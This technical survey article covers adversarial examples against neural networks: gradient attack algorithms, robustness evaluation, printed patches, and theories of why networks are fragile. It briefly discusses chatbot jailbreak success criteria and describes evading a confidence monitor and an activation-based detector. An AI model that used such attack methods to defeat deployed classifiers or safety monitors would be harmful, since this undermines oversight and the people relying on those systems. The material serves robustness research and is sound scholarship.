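# Vulnerabilities of neural networks to adversarial and self-referential inputs

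## What a crafted input is and what counts as a failure

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets from examples. Networks sort photographs, filter email, transcribe speech and write text, and the best of them make few mistakes on ordinary inputs. But someone who wants to make a network fail can often find a crafted input that does so. A crafted input is one that a person has chosen or built, usually by search, to make a system fail. It might be a photograph with changes too faint to notice, a string of characters that rarely appeared in the training text, or a question about the answer the network will give to that question. The field that studies these inputs, adversarial machine learning, started with spam filters, spread to image recognition with deep networks from 2013 and now deals largely with language models.

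### Networks, loss and two gradients

An image classifier is a network that names the object in a picture. Its input x is a list of numbers from 0 to 1, one for the brightness of each pixel in each colour. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels gives 3,072 numbers. The network passes this list through a series of layers, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums. The last layer produces one score per class. The softmax formula then turns these scores into class probabilities. It raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total of the results, so that the probabilities are positive and add up to 1. The answer f(x) is the class with the highest probability. The softmax doesn't guarantee that answers with a probability of 0.99 are right 99 times in 100, and a network can give a nonsensical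 answer a probability of 0.99 on a crafted input.

Training requires a measure of error, called the loss. For a classifier, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class y, so L = −log p(y). The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is a list of slopes, one for each weight, showing how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats with new examples.

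The same calculation works with the weights fixed and the picture free to change. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input has one slope per pixel, and a step uphill along it makes the correct answer less likely. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* points out that the property that makes networks trainable also makes them easy to attack. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proves that for a convolutional network (the standard design for images) with two classes and random weights, one short gradient step flips the answer with a probability of at least 0.95. For typical inputs, the size of the step is on the order of the picture's length as a vector divided by √d, where d is the number of input values. The proof assumes smooth activation functions and a fixed number of layers. It covers only untrained networks, so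 evidence about trained ones has to come from experiments.

A language model applies the same methods to text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary, often with 50,000 entries or more. The network takes a sequence of tokens and returns a probability for each entry in the vocabulary being the next token. Training on a very large body of text lowers the loss on the token that actually came next. To write, the program draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the network again.

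A network with only this training continues text, so it may follow a question with another question. Developers therefore train it further on sample conversations and people's ratings of its answers, until it mostly follows instructions and refuses some requests, such as those for help with a weapon. The further training makes these refusals more likely by adjusting the same weights that produce all the network's other answers, and a prompt can make the refusals unlikely again.

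### From spam filters to photographs

Early spam filters weighed the words in a message, and spammers soon learned to misspell incriminating words and add harmless ones. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models this contest as a formal game. Its filter scores each word by how much more typical it is of spam than of legitimate mail, and flags any message whose total score passes a threshold. Each change to a message has a cost for the spammer, whose best move is the lowest-cost set of changes that brings the total below the threshold, or no change if that set costs more than a delivered message is worth. In the same year, the programmer John Graham-Cumming sent himself one message 10,000 times, each time with a fixed number of random extra words, and used the copies that got through to train a second filter that picked the best words to add, according to a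 BBC article excerpted in Slashdot's *Armoring Spam Against Anti-Spam Filters* (2004).

Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, date the field to 2004 and complain that many papers on deep networks write as if it had begun ten years later. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, cites an earlier instance in work by Kearns and Li from 1988. In 2013 the research turned to deep networks. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest change r to a picture x that would make the network's answer f(x + r) a class of their choice. They succeeded with every picture they tried, on every network. Photographs that the image network AlexNet had classified correctly were classified as "ostrich" after an average change of about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. They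 named the altered pictures adversarial examples. Biggio and other colleagues independently found a similar gradient method the same year, and NIST credits both groups.

### Crafted, noisy, rare and ambiguous inputs

The term adversarial example has two meanings. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) uses it for any input an attacker has designed to cause a mistake, which includes every crafted input. Most of the literature uses it only for an ordinary input that has been changed slightly so that the network gets it wrong, while a person would judge it the same as before. The narrow sense is more useful because it separates these altered inputs from those that have no original to compare them with, such as a spam message written from scratch.

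A crafted change to an input reduces a network's accuracy far more than random noise of the same size. Szegedy and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits. They enlarged the crafted changes until a small network misclassified every digit, which took a standard deviation of only about 0.06. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors in the same network, and even noise with a standard deviation of 1, which leaves the digits hardly readable, left 51% of the answers correct. The inputs that break a network therefore lie very close to ordinary ones, in directions that random noise almost never takes.

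Rare natural inputs also cause failures. Gilmer and colleagues give the examples of a stop sign blown over by the wind and a pedestrian wearing a T-shirt with a road sign printed on it. No one designed these to fool a car. If a vandal had knocked the sign over, the same picture would be a crafted input, so the distinction depends on where an input came from. This matters for measurement because a test on a random sample of road scenes estimates how often natural inputs cause errors, while an attacker who can find one failing input may send it every time.

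Attackers can craft inputs without a sophisticated search. NIST describes a commercial detector of phishing pages, which are fake websites that collect passwords. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, researchers identified 100 that attackers had made to evade it. The attackers had used cropping, masking and blurring, with no sign of gradient methods.

Ambiguous inputs need separate treatment because they have no single right answer. If half of all viewers see a blurred shape as a cat and half see it as a dog, we learn nothing about a network from its choosing either one. Crafting can also produce such pictures, which makes it unclear whether the network has failed.

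### The standard of correctness

A computer can search for inputs that raise a network's loss, but it cannot certify that the network's answers to them are wrong. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* notes that people call an input adversarial when it looks normal to them. One can gradually blend any picture into one with a different label, so the right answer changes somewhere along the way. A network with no weakness would change its answer where people change theirs. Researchers rarely ask people where that is, and instead assume that every picture within a set distance of the original keeps the original's label.

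*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) tested that assumption in a small human study. The researchers had trained a network that set a new record on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. After an attack that could change each colour value by up to 8/255, the network still classified 73.71% of the 10,000 test pictures correctly. This robust accuracy is an upper estimate, since a stronger attack might find more errors. Three people and the language model GPT-4 then classified the altered versions of the 2,629 pictures that the network got wrong. The researchers counted a picture as valid if two of the four named its original class, or if one person did so with high confidence. By that rule, 727 pictures were invalid. For 39% of these, most of the people made the same wrong choice as the network, because the attack had drawn a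 recognisable object of another class. Excluding the invalid pictures raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49%.

The figure of 727 is rough because all three raters belonged to the research team. Even after the study's correction to the score, the network was wrong by a human standard on 1,902 pictures, nearly three quarters of the disputed set, so the vulnerability remains.

An attack on a virus scanner succeeds if the malicious program gets past the scanner and still does its damage, whatever the program looks like. Success is much harder to define for language models. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that an attack on a chatbot succeeds when the reply is "harmful", a term with no formal definition. Early studies searched the reply for set phrases. Later ones mostly use a second language model as the judge, and many such judges count any reply that is not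 a refusal as a success, even when its content is harmless. People who are not experts also struggle to judge replies, for instance to tell whether instructions for a bomb would work. Success rates for attacks on chatbots therefore depend far more on who or what did the judging than error rates on photographs do.

### Budget, access and transfer

To compare attacks, researchers set a perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change the attacker may make to the input. The attacker looks for the change δ that makes the loss L(x + δ, y) as large as possible while the size of δ stays within ε. "Size" can mean the largest change to any one value, the length of δ as a vector, or the number of values that differ. Under the first definition, a budget of 8/255 lets each colour value in an image move by at most 8 of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest, about 3% of the range.

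None of these measures matches human sight well. Gilmer and colleagues note that shifting the whole picture by one pixel counts as a large change under all of them, though hardly anyone would notice it. They also looked for a real product whose attacker would need to make an undetectable change and found no convincing case. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally can crop the picture visibly as long as viewers can still follow the fight, and a thief with a stolen phone may hold anything up to its camera. The budget is best understood as a laboratory convention. Failure within it shows that a network is not robust, but a network that passes may still fail on changes outside it.

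Chatbot research has no comparable convention. Rando and colleagues explain that limiting changes to an image makes sense because the right answer depends on the input, so replacing a picture of a cat with one of a dog doesn't show that a classifier has failed. A chatbot's harmful reply is unacceptable whatever the prompt, so any prompt counts as a legitimate attack. Some cases are still trivial, such as asking the chatbot to repeat a harmful sentence word for word.

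The second limit is the attacker's access to the network. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's weights and can compute its gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only outputs, as Graham-Cumming did when he checked which of his messages arrived, and has to learn from repeated queries. According to NIST, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, for example of the design but not the weights. Biggio and Roli point out that even a black-box attacker knows something about the system. Someone attacking an animal classifier knows at least that it takes pixels and that it learned from pictures of animals.

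An attacker without access can also train a substitute network, craft inputs against it and send them to the real target. This works when the inputs transfer, meaning that an input crafted against one system also fools another. Szegedy and colleagues measured transfer with two networks of the same design, each trained on a different half of 60,000 handwritten digits. Digits changed just enough to fool the first network fooled the second only 5.9% of the time, compared with an ordinary error rate of about 2%. When they enlarged the changes from a standard deviation of about 0.06 to 0.1, the rate rose to 43%, while random noise of that size produced an error rate of 2.7%. These were small networks on an easy task, but the result makes it hard to attribute the failures to quirks of a single training run. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) stresses that simple linear classifiers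 have the same problem as deep networks.

### Three families of crafted input

The first family consists of small perturbations found by search. In the standard example, the perturbed photograph still looks like its original subject, but the network's label changes to "ostrich".

Inputs in the second family exploit what training left out or put in. The vocabulary of OpenAI's early GPT models contains a token for "SolidGoldMagikarp", the name of a Reddit user. The string appeared often enough in the data used to build the vocabulary to get its own token, but it apparently hardly appeared in the text used to train the weights. When users asked some of these models to repeat it, the models returned an unrelated word. There is no original input for the string to stay close to, but the failure is still clear because anyone can check whether a model has repeated a word.

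"This sentence is false" belongs to the third family, the self-referential inputs. A model can't correctly label it "true" or "false", because each answer implies the other. Failure on this input therefore can't be defined as departing from the correct label. It could instead mean giving a confident verdict where none is available, or reporting a contradiction in a similar sentence that is harmless.

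Self-reference takes two easily confused forms: an input can refer to itself, as the liar sentence does, or a process can feed a system's output back to it as input. Every language model does the latter when it appends its last token and continues, and developers do it on a larger scale when they train a new model on text that an older one wrote. The text in such a loop may be about baking bread and never mention itself. An input can also refer to itself without a loop, as in the question "Will your answer to this question be no?", to which "yes" and "no" are both wrong answers.

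## How adversarial images are found

An attacker searches the pictures within the perturbation budget for one that the image classifier gets wrong. There are too many to try them all. Even if each of the 3,072 values in a small colour picture could only move up or down by the full budget, there would be 2^3072 candidates. Most attacks therefore follow the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture.

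### One step along the gradient

For a small change δ, the slopes predict the new loss:

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_dδ_d

Here gᵢ is the slope for the i-th value of the picture and δᵢ is the change to that value, which must lie between −ε and ε. Each term depends only on its own δᵢ, so the attacker can maximise the terms separately. Where the slope is positive, the best choice is +ε, and where it is negative, −ε. This gives the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* introduced:

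x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The attack changes a pixel value that barely affects the loss by as much as one that affects it strongly. It requires only one gradient computation.

A linear classifier shows how many tiny changes can add up. Suppose that it multiplies each of 3,072 inputs by a weight of +0.02 or −0.02, adds the products, and outputs "cat" if the total score is positive. If each input can change by at most 8/255, or about 0.0314, it can shift the score by up to 0.02 × 0.0314 ≈ 0.00063. If every input changes by the maximum amount and all the shifts are in the same direction, the score moves by 3,072 × 0.00063 ≈ 1.93. If the signs are random, most of the shifts cancel, and the standard deviation of the total is only √3,072 × 0.00063 ≈ 0.035, which is smaller by a factor of √3,072, or about 55. The aligned changes would lower an image's score from 1.5 to −0.43 and its softmax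 probability of "cat" from 0.82 to 0.39. Random signs would need a fluctuation of 43 standard deviations to flip the same answer.

For a linear classifier, the prediction is exact, and FGSM finds the most damaging change within the budget. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* tested a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. With a budget of 0.25, its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. In a deep network, the slopes vary as the picture changes, so the prediction is only approximate. A single step still made a deeper digit network misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits, and the network gave its wrong answers an average probability of 97.6%. Changes of this size (0.25) are plainly visible, though people can still read the digits. On a large photograph, a budget of 0.007 was enough to change the answer of GoogLeNet, a leading image network of the time.

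### Many small steps

A single large step can overshoot, because the slopes at the starting point may be wrong a short distance away. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes small steps and recomputes the slopes after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the case for it as the standard attack. It works as follows:

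1. Start at a random point within the budget around the original picture.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss and move every value by a small step α in the direction of its sign.
3. Project the result back into the budget: any value that has moved more than ε from the original returns to the limit, and any value below 0 or above 1 returns to that range.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times, often 20 to 100.
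5. Restart from another random point, and keep the most damaging picture from all the runs.

A pixel with a brightness of 0.500 and a budget of 0.031 can range from 0.469 to 0.531. Four upward steps of 0.010 would bring it to 0.540, so the projection moves it back to 0.531. If the slope later changes sign, the pixel can move down again, which is impossible in FGSM because it takes only one step.

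Restarts guard against a run that stops at a low local maximum of the loss. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The runs ended at maxima that were far apart but had nearly the same loss, with no extreme outliers. The researchers conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better, though they acknowledged that isolated higher maxima might exist. Their conjecture depends on the gradients being usable.

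### The smallest change that works

PGD fixes the size of the change and maximises the damage. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, instead fix the result, a target class t chosen by the attacker, and look for the smallest change that produces it. Their attack minimises

‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ), where f(x′) = max( max_{i≠t} Zᵢ(x′) − Z_t(x′), −κ )

The first term is the squared length of the change, and the second is a penalty for failing to fool the network. Zᵢ is the network's score for class i before the softmax. With κ set to 0, f is positive while any other class outscores the target and falls to zero once the target's score matches the highest of the others. A larger κ makes the search continue until the target leads by κ.

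The constant c sets the penalty for failing to fool the network. The picture stays unchanged if c is too small, and the size of the change stops affecting the search if c is too large. Carlini and Wagner therefore look for the smallest c that works by repeatedly halving the range of candidates. In their comparison of methods, they tried 20 values of c per picture, with 10,000 gradient steps for each value. To keep pixels between 0 and 1, they write each one as (tanh(w) + 1)/2 and search over w, which can be any number.

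Szegedy and colleagues had already minimised a sum of this kind, with the ordinary training loss as the penalty. Carlini and Wagner compared seven penalties and found that this one performed worst, with a factor of three between the best and the worst. The cause is the softmax, which makes the target's probability hardly respond to small changes in the picture when the network is nearly certain of its answer. The slope averaged about one millionth at the original picture and one half at the nearest adversarial example. So a value of c large enough to start the search is about a million times too large when the picture approaches the boundary.

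This detail determined whether defensive distillation, a training method that smooths a network's probabilities, appeared to work as a defence. It had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but the new attack succeeded on every picture.

### Why AutoAttack combines four attacks

PGD normally maximizes the same training loss, so it can fail for the same reason. Researchers call the general problem gradient masking, meaning that adversarial examples exist but the gradients don't lead to them. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, examined a network whose scores were so large that the computer rounded nearly every gradient value to zero. Dividing all the scores by a constant made PGD far more effective without changing any of the network's answers.

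Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- APGD-CE is a version of PGD that halves its step size when progress stalls and resumes from the best picture so far.
- APGD-DLR works the same way, but its loss divides the gap between two scores by another gap, so that multiplying all the scores by a constant has no effect.
- FAB looks for the smallest change that crosses into another class.
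- Square Attack uses no gradients at all.

A picture counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. The combination matters because a network may defeat one attack and not another. Croce and Hein's results show this for three networks published as defences by Atzmon et al., Pang et al. and Xiao et al. The figures are the percentage of CIFAR-10 test pictures still classified correctly at a budget of about 8/255.

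| Network | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four | Originally published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atzmon | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 | 43.17 |
| Pang | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.40 |
| Xiao | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.40 |

The second network appears to have 89% robust accuracy when tested with APGD-CE alone, but it actually has none. FAB found no adversarial images for the third network. The combined figure for that network is lower than the figure for any single attack because the attacks succeeded on different pictures. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original publication for 48 of the 49 deterministic networks in the study, and the difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 of them.

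The AutoAttack score is still only an upper estimate of true robust accuracy, which Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, define as the share of pictures for which no change within the budget succeeds. No attack can search every such change. A lower limit requires a mathematical proof about the network. For one digit-recognition network in Croce and Hein's study, AutoAttack gave 93.96% and a proof guaranteed 93.32%, so the true value lies between them. Few networks have a guarantee that tight. AutoAttack also runs the same attacks on every network, and an adaptive attack, designed for a particular defence, may find more adversarial images. RobustBench, the main leaderboard for such defences, therefore lists a "best known" accuracy beside each AutoAttack score, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically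 Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

### How PGD tests still mislead

Weak tests still produce high robustness scores. In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers by reinforcement learning, in which the network guesses a class and is rewarded if the guess is right. On CIFAR-10, a six-layer network's accuracy under PGD rose from 5% with ordinary training to 56%. Reinforcement learning had made the gradients smaller and their direction erratic from step to step, so PGD often failed to find adversarial examples. But examples crafted against an ordinarily trained network still fooled the new one. The 56% therefore mostly measures how badly PGD performs on this network, and Zou and colleagues conclude that the vulnerable regions remain.

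The number of steps can matter as much. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026), which proposes its own defence, reports that the scores of two earlier defences, MART and UIAT, fell sharply as the number of attack steps rose from 10 towards 500. The choice of software also changes the result. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) rated attacks by how closely they matched the best result that any tested attack had achieved on the same network. On CIFAR-10, one public library's version of APGD scored 90.9% and another's scored 26%. They attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss.

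A sound test at one budget may also be a poor guide to robustness at another. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, trained two small networks on pictures of clothing, using PGD examples with a budget of 0.1 for one and 0.2 for the other. They kept 73% and 75% of their answers, respectively, when tested at 0.1, but 8% and 68% at 0.2. Durgule also recorded the loss at every PGD step and argues that the two networks' similar loss curves hide a large difference in robustness. But the curves come from attacks at 0.1, where the networks are about equally robust, which weakens the argument.

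### Attacks without gradients

An attacker who sees only a network's outputs can estimate the gradient by changing the picture slightly and measuring how the scores change. Changing one value at a time takes 1,568 queries per gradient for a 28 by 28 grey picture, because the picture has 784 values and the loss must be measured with each one raised and then lowered. SPSA instead changes all the values at once in a random pattern of increases and decreases, measures the loss with the pattern added and then with it subtracted, and averages the results over several patterns. With 16 patterns, this takes 32 queries. The estimate is rough but often accurate enough to use for increasing the loss.

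Researchers also use such attacks to check for gradient masking, since an attack with less information shouldn't do better than one with more. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) tested SPSA against PGD on two neural networks and on classifiers that compare each input with stored examples. SPSA was weaker in every case but one, a classifier whose gradients were masked. If SPSA does better, something is wrong with the gradients, but a weaker result doesn't rule out masking, because 16 patterns may simply give a poor estimate.

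Square Attack shifts the colours in a randomly placed square without estimating gradients. It keeps the change if it brings the network closer to an error, and otherwise discards it and tries another square. AutoAttack limits it to 5,000 queries per picture. On CIFAR-10 it is usually weaker than the gradient attacks, but on all nine digit-recognition networks that Croce and Hein tested, it did at least as well as each of AutoAttack's other three attacks.

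Transfer attacks need even less access, because the attacker runs PGD or the Carlini-Wagner attack against a substitute network. A larger margin κ makes an example more likely to fool the target too, since one that barely crosses the substitute's boundary may fall on the correct side of the target's. Carlini and Wagner used such high-confidence examples to transfer attacks from an ordinary network to a distilled one. Transfer normally does less damage than a direct attack. For example, the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist attacks kept 46% accuracy under direct attack and 64% under transfer. When transferred examples do more damage than direct ones, the target's gradients are probably masked.

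### One change for many pictures, and printed objects

The attacks so far compute a new change for every picture. This isn't necessary for the linear classifier of 3s and 7s, because its slopes depend only on its weights. A single pattern, the signs of those weights, is the best attack on every digit. The attacker adds it to digits of one class and subtracts it from those of the other.

In a deep network, the gradient of the loss differs from picture to picture, so an attacker who wants one pattern for all of them has to find a compromise. They add the same pattern δ to a large sample of pictures, sum the loss over them, follow the gradient of the total, and project δ back into the budget after every step. The attacker can then add the resulting universal perturbation to new pictures without further computation or access to the network.

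A printed adversarial object has to work even though the attacker can't control the distance, angle, lighting or camera. Carlini and Wagner cite an early experiment by Kurakin and colleagues in which adversarial images remained effective after being photographed. To make this reliable, the search simulates varied viewing conditions. At every step it creates random versions of the object by rotating, shrinking, brightening or blurring it, computes a gradient for each version and follows the average. AutoAttack likewise averages 20 gradients per step when attacking networks that contain a random component.

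Printed attacks also need a different limit on how the image may change. A faint change over a whole scene would be lost in the camera's noise, and the attacker can't alter some parts of the scene, such as the sky behind a road sign. The attacker instead changes only the area covered by a patch or sticker, using any colours. If the search also varies the background and the patch's position, the same patch can work in many scenes. The patch is easy to see, so the attack relies on people ignoring it or taking it for decoration.

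### Confident answers to unrecognisable pictures

The same searches can produce the opposite failure, in which the network gives a confident answer for an image where a person sees nothing recognizable. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) traces these "fooling images" to 2015 work by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, who made them by evolutionary search, which repeatedly mutates images and keeps those with the highest scores.

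Adversarial images can also be found with gradients. Salvatore and colleagues start from random noise and raise the probability the network assigns to a chosen class step by step until it passes 0.9. The search has no original picture to stay close to, so the only limit is that every value must remain between 0 and 1. With an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the search could reach any of the ten classes, and the pictures still looked like noise.

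The experiment was repeated with CLIP, a model that rates how well a picture matches a caption. Real photographs typically score about 0.3 against a vague caption such as "an image of a cat". The search produced pictures that scored at least 0.6, and it worked just as well when the caption was a meaningless string of letters, so a high score is poor evidence that a picture shows what the caption describes.

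Borji's own experiments start from a real photograph and heavily distort it while preserving the network's label. The attack reverses both parts of PGD. It lowers the loss to preserve the correct label, and its projection enlarges any change smaller than a set minimum. On CIFAR-10, the largest changes had an L2 norm of about 16, roughly nine times the maximum under a budget of 8/255. The network kept the original label on every picture, with a confidence of nearly 1.

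In a pilot test of the same pictures, five people named the right class for 85% of the unaltered photographs, 63% of those with a change of length 5 and 8% of those with a change of length 16. The last figure is based on only 12 judgements. People did about equally badly on pictures with random noise of the same length, so the pilot doesn't show that crafted changes make objects harder for people to recognize than random noise does. It does support the point that the network's confidence in its answer stays high after people can no longer recognize the object.

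It is debatable whether the network has made a mistake, since its answer matches the photograph that the attacker started from. Its high confidence is harder to justify. A second network with a different design recovered the label for only 49% of the most heavily altered pictures, so much of what kept the first network's confidence high was specific to that network. A monitor that flags low-confidence answers caught none of the pictures. Another detector, which measures how far the network's internal activity lies from its usual range, caught all of them at first, but it caught none after Borji added that distance to the quantity the search minimises.

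## Why small perturbations change the answer

Attackers have found adversarial examples for nearly every image classifier they have tried, and researchers still disagree about the cause. Any explanation has to account for three facts. Crafted changes cause far more errors than random noise of the same size. The altered images often also fool networks the attacker never saw. Adversarial training, in which a network learns from inputs crafted to fool it, makes the network harder to fool but does not make it safe.

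*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence that a photograph lies close to a broad stretch of the decision boundary, the surface at which a network's answer changes. The researchers measured the distance to the boundary from 100 CIFAR-10 photographs. For each photograph they looked for the smallest change that reached the boundary, then for the smallest one at right angles to it, and continued until they had 50 directions. The distances grew slowly and smoothly, and in an ordinarily trained network even the fiftieth change was too faint to notice. The boundary was also nearby along most random mixtures of these directions. It would have been missing from most of them if adversarial examples lay in small, isolated pockets that ordinary pictures almost never hit, as Szegedy and colleagues first suspected. The study covered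 only 50 of 3,072 directions, so the result may not hold in the rest.

### Thousands of small effects

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* attributes this sensitivity to linearity, which lets an attacker add up thousands of tiny effects into a large one. Linearity could also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Networks trained for the same task learn similar weights, so a change that lines up with one network's weights roughly lines up with another's.

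But linearity alone doesn't make the sum large. In the earlier example, the linear "cat" classifier used 3,072 inputs, and a budget of 8/255 could shift its score by 1.93. With the same budget, the score of a linear classifier that used only ten inputs, each with a weight of 0.5, would shift by at most 0.16. Something else has to explain why training makes networks rely on so many weak signals.

If the loss were linear, one step along the gradient would do as much damage as many. Salvatore and colleagues argue that the curvature of the loss must matter, because PGD, which takes many steps, clearly beats FGSM, which takes one. Paiton and colleagues found that adversarial training makes decision boundaries flatter as well as more distant from the inputs. If excessive linearity were the problem, one might expect the training to make them more curved. Their finding suggests that a flat boundary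 is harmless if it is far enough away, but it doesn't refute the linearity explanation, because a flat boundary is different from a linear loss.

### Signals that people ignore

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) looked for the cause in the training data. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, they define a feature as any quantity computed from a picture that helps to predict its label. The outline of an ear is a robust feature because it survives small changes to the picture. Non-robust features also help to predict the label on ordinary pictures, but people don't notice them, and a tiny change can make them predict the wrong label. Training a network only for accuracy does not discourage it from using them.

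In their main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues started with an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. For each training photograph, they picked a new class at random, used PGD to alter the photograph slightly so that the network chose that class, and changed the label to match. To a person, the resulting collection looks mislabelled, with dogs labelled as ships, for example. They then trained a new network on this collection alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels. It classified about 63% of them correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. Because the new labels were random, the visible subject of a training photograph gave no clue to its label, so the new network must have learned to classify from the slight alterations.

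A harsher version gave all the images of each class, such as dogs, the same wrong label. A network that learned from the visible subjects would misclassify nearly every normal photograph, but the network trained on these images still classified about 44% of them correctly.

Non-robust features would explain transfer, since networks trained on similar photographs should learn the same ones. They would also explain why adversarially trained networks lose accuracy on ordinary pictures, because these networks have to give up useful signals. But not every adversarial example contains useful signals. In *Adversarial Examples Are Just Bugs, Too*, Preetum Nakkiran (2019) constructed examples that fooled one network but didn't transfer, and that contained nothing a second network could learn from. The relabelling experiment shows that perturbations can contain real information about the target class,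 but not how the network represents it, so the superposition explanation below is still possible.

### What high dimensions make likely

Some researchers argue that any classifier that misclassifies a few points will have such a point close to almost every input, simply because inputs contain so many numbers. In *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), Gilmer, Metz and colleagues tested this with an artificial task, in which a network had to tell whether a point in 500 dimensions lay on a sphere of radius 1 or a concentric one of radius 1.3. One network made no errors on 20 million random points, yet a gradient search found points on the spheres that the network misclassified.

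On a high-dimensional sphere, even a small error region can be close to most points. For a random point on a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions, each coordinate is typically about 1/√d in size, or 0.045 when d is 500. If a network is wrong on the 1% of the sphere where the first coordinate is highest, the error region begins 2.33 standard deviations above zero, at about 0.10. A typical point, whose first coordinate is near zero, therefore has to move only about 0.10 to reach it, while two random points on the sphere are about 1.41 apart. No other error region covering 1% of the sphere would be farther from typical points. Reducing the error rate to one in ten million increases the distance to only about 0.23.

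*Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (Shafahi and colleagues, 2018) extends this reasoning to data spread through a high-dimensional cube, such as the cube of all possible pictures. Its limits on robustness hold for every classifier, but they weaken when the data are concentrated in a small part of the cube, as photographs are. Salvatore and colleagues estimate that photographs of one class vary in only about 20 dimensions. On a sphere in 20 dimensions, a typical point is about 0.5 from the 1% error region, five times as far as in 500 dimensions. An attacker can also use images outside the set of natural photographs, which limits on natural data errors don't cover. A theorem about every classifier also can't explain why networks are more fragile than people, because it would apply equally to a person with the same error rate.

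The theorem by Daniely and Mehalel on untrained convolutional networks makes no such assumption about the data and applies to any input whose values are limited in size. The network's answer is the sign of its output. The proof shows that, with high probability over the random weights, the output is within a constant a of zero, the gradient at the input has length at least another constant C, and the gradient changes by at most C/3 within a distance of 2a/C. If an attacker moves the input that distance along the gradient, toward the opposite sign, the slope stays at least 2C/3. The output then changes by at least (2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3, which is more than a, so the answer flips.

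The network is close enough to linear over the distance the attacker needs, which supports the linear explanation for untrained networks. The proof requires that the layers don't widen too much from one to the next, and it excludes ReLU, the most common activation function, because ReLU has a sharp corner at zero. Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that the result holds for ReLU too. A network with random weights has learned nothing from data, so non-robust features can't be responsible for its fragility, but its answers are also meaningless. The theorem shows that training starts from a fragile network, but it doesn't explain why so much of the fragility remains after training.

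### Features packed too closely together

Researchers who study the inside of networks use "feature" for a property, such as "striped" or "written in French", that a network represents as a direction in its internal activity. A layer with n neurons has room for only n directions at right angles to one another. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) examined how small networks represent more features than that by letting the directions overlap. This is superposition. It usually works because only a few features are present at a time, but overlapping features interfere. If feature i has activation aᵢ and direction vᵢ, the network reads feature j as

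aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over all the other features i

Suppose the "cat" direction overlaps by 0.05 with the directions of 100 unrelated features. An ordinary picture that fully activates three of these features adds 0.15 to the reading for "cat". An attacker who activates all 100 by 0.1 each adds 0.5. As in the linear explanation, many small effects add up, and here so many irrelevant features affect the answer because their directions overlap with "cat".

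Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on small networks that compressed 100 features into 20 neurons and then reconstructed them. Such networks pack in more features when each feature is rarer, so the researchers could control the packing by changing the data. Across 30 networks, more packing generally went with more vulnerability, except for a dip where the features were arranged in opposite pairs. Making networks more robust through adversarial training also reduced the packing. Small networks trained without it had about twice as much interference between features on average.

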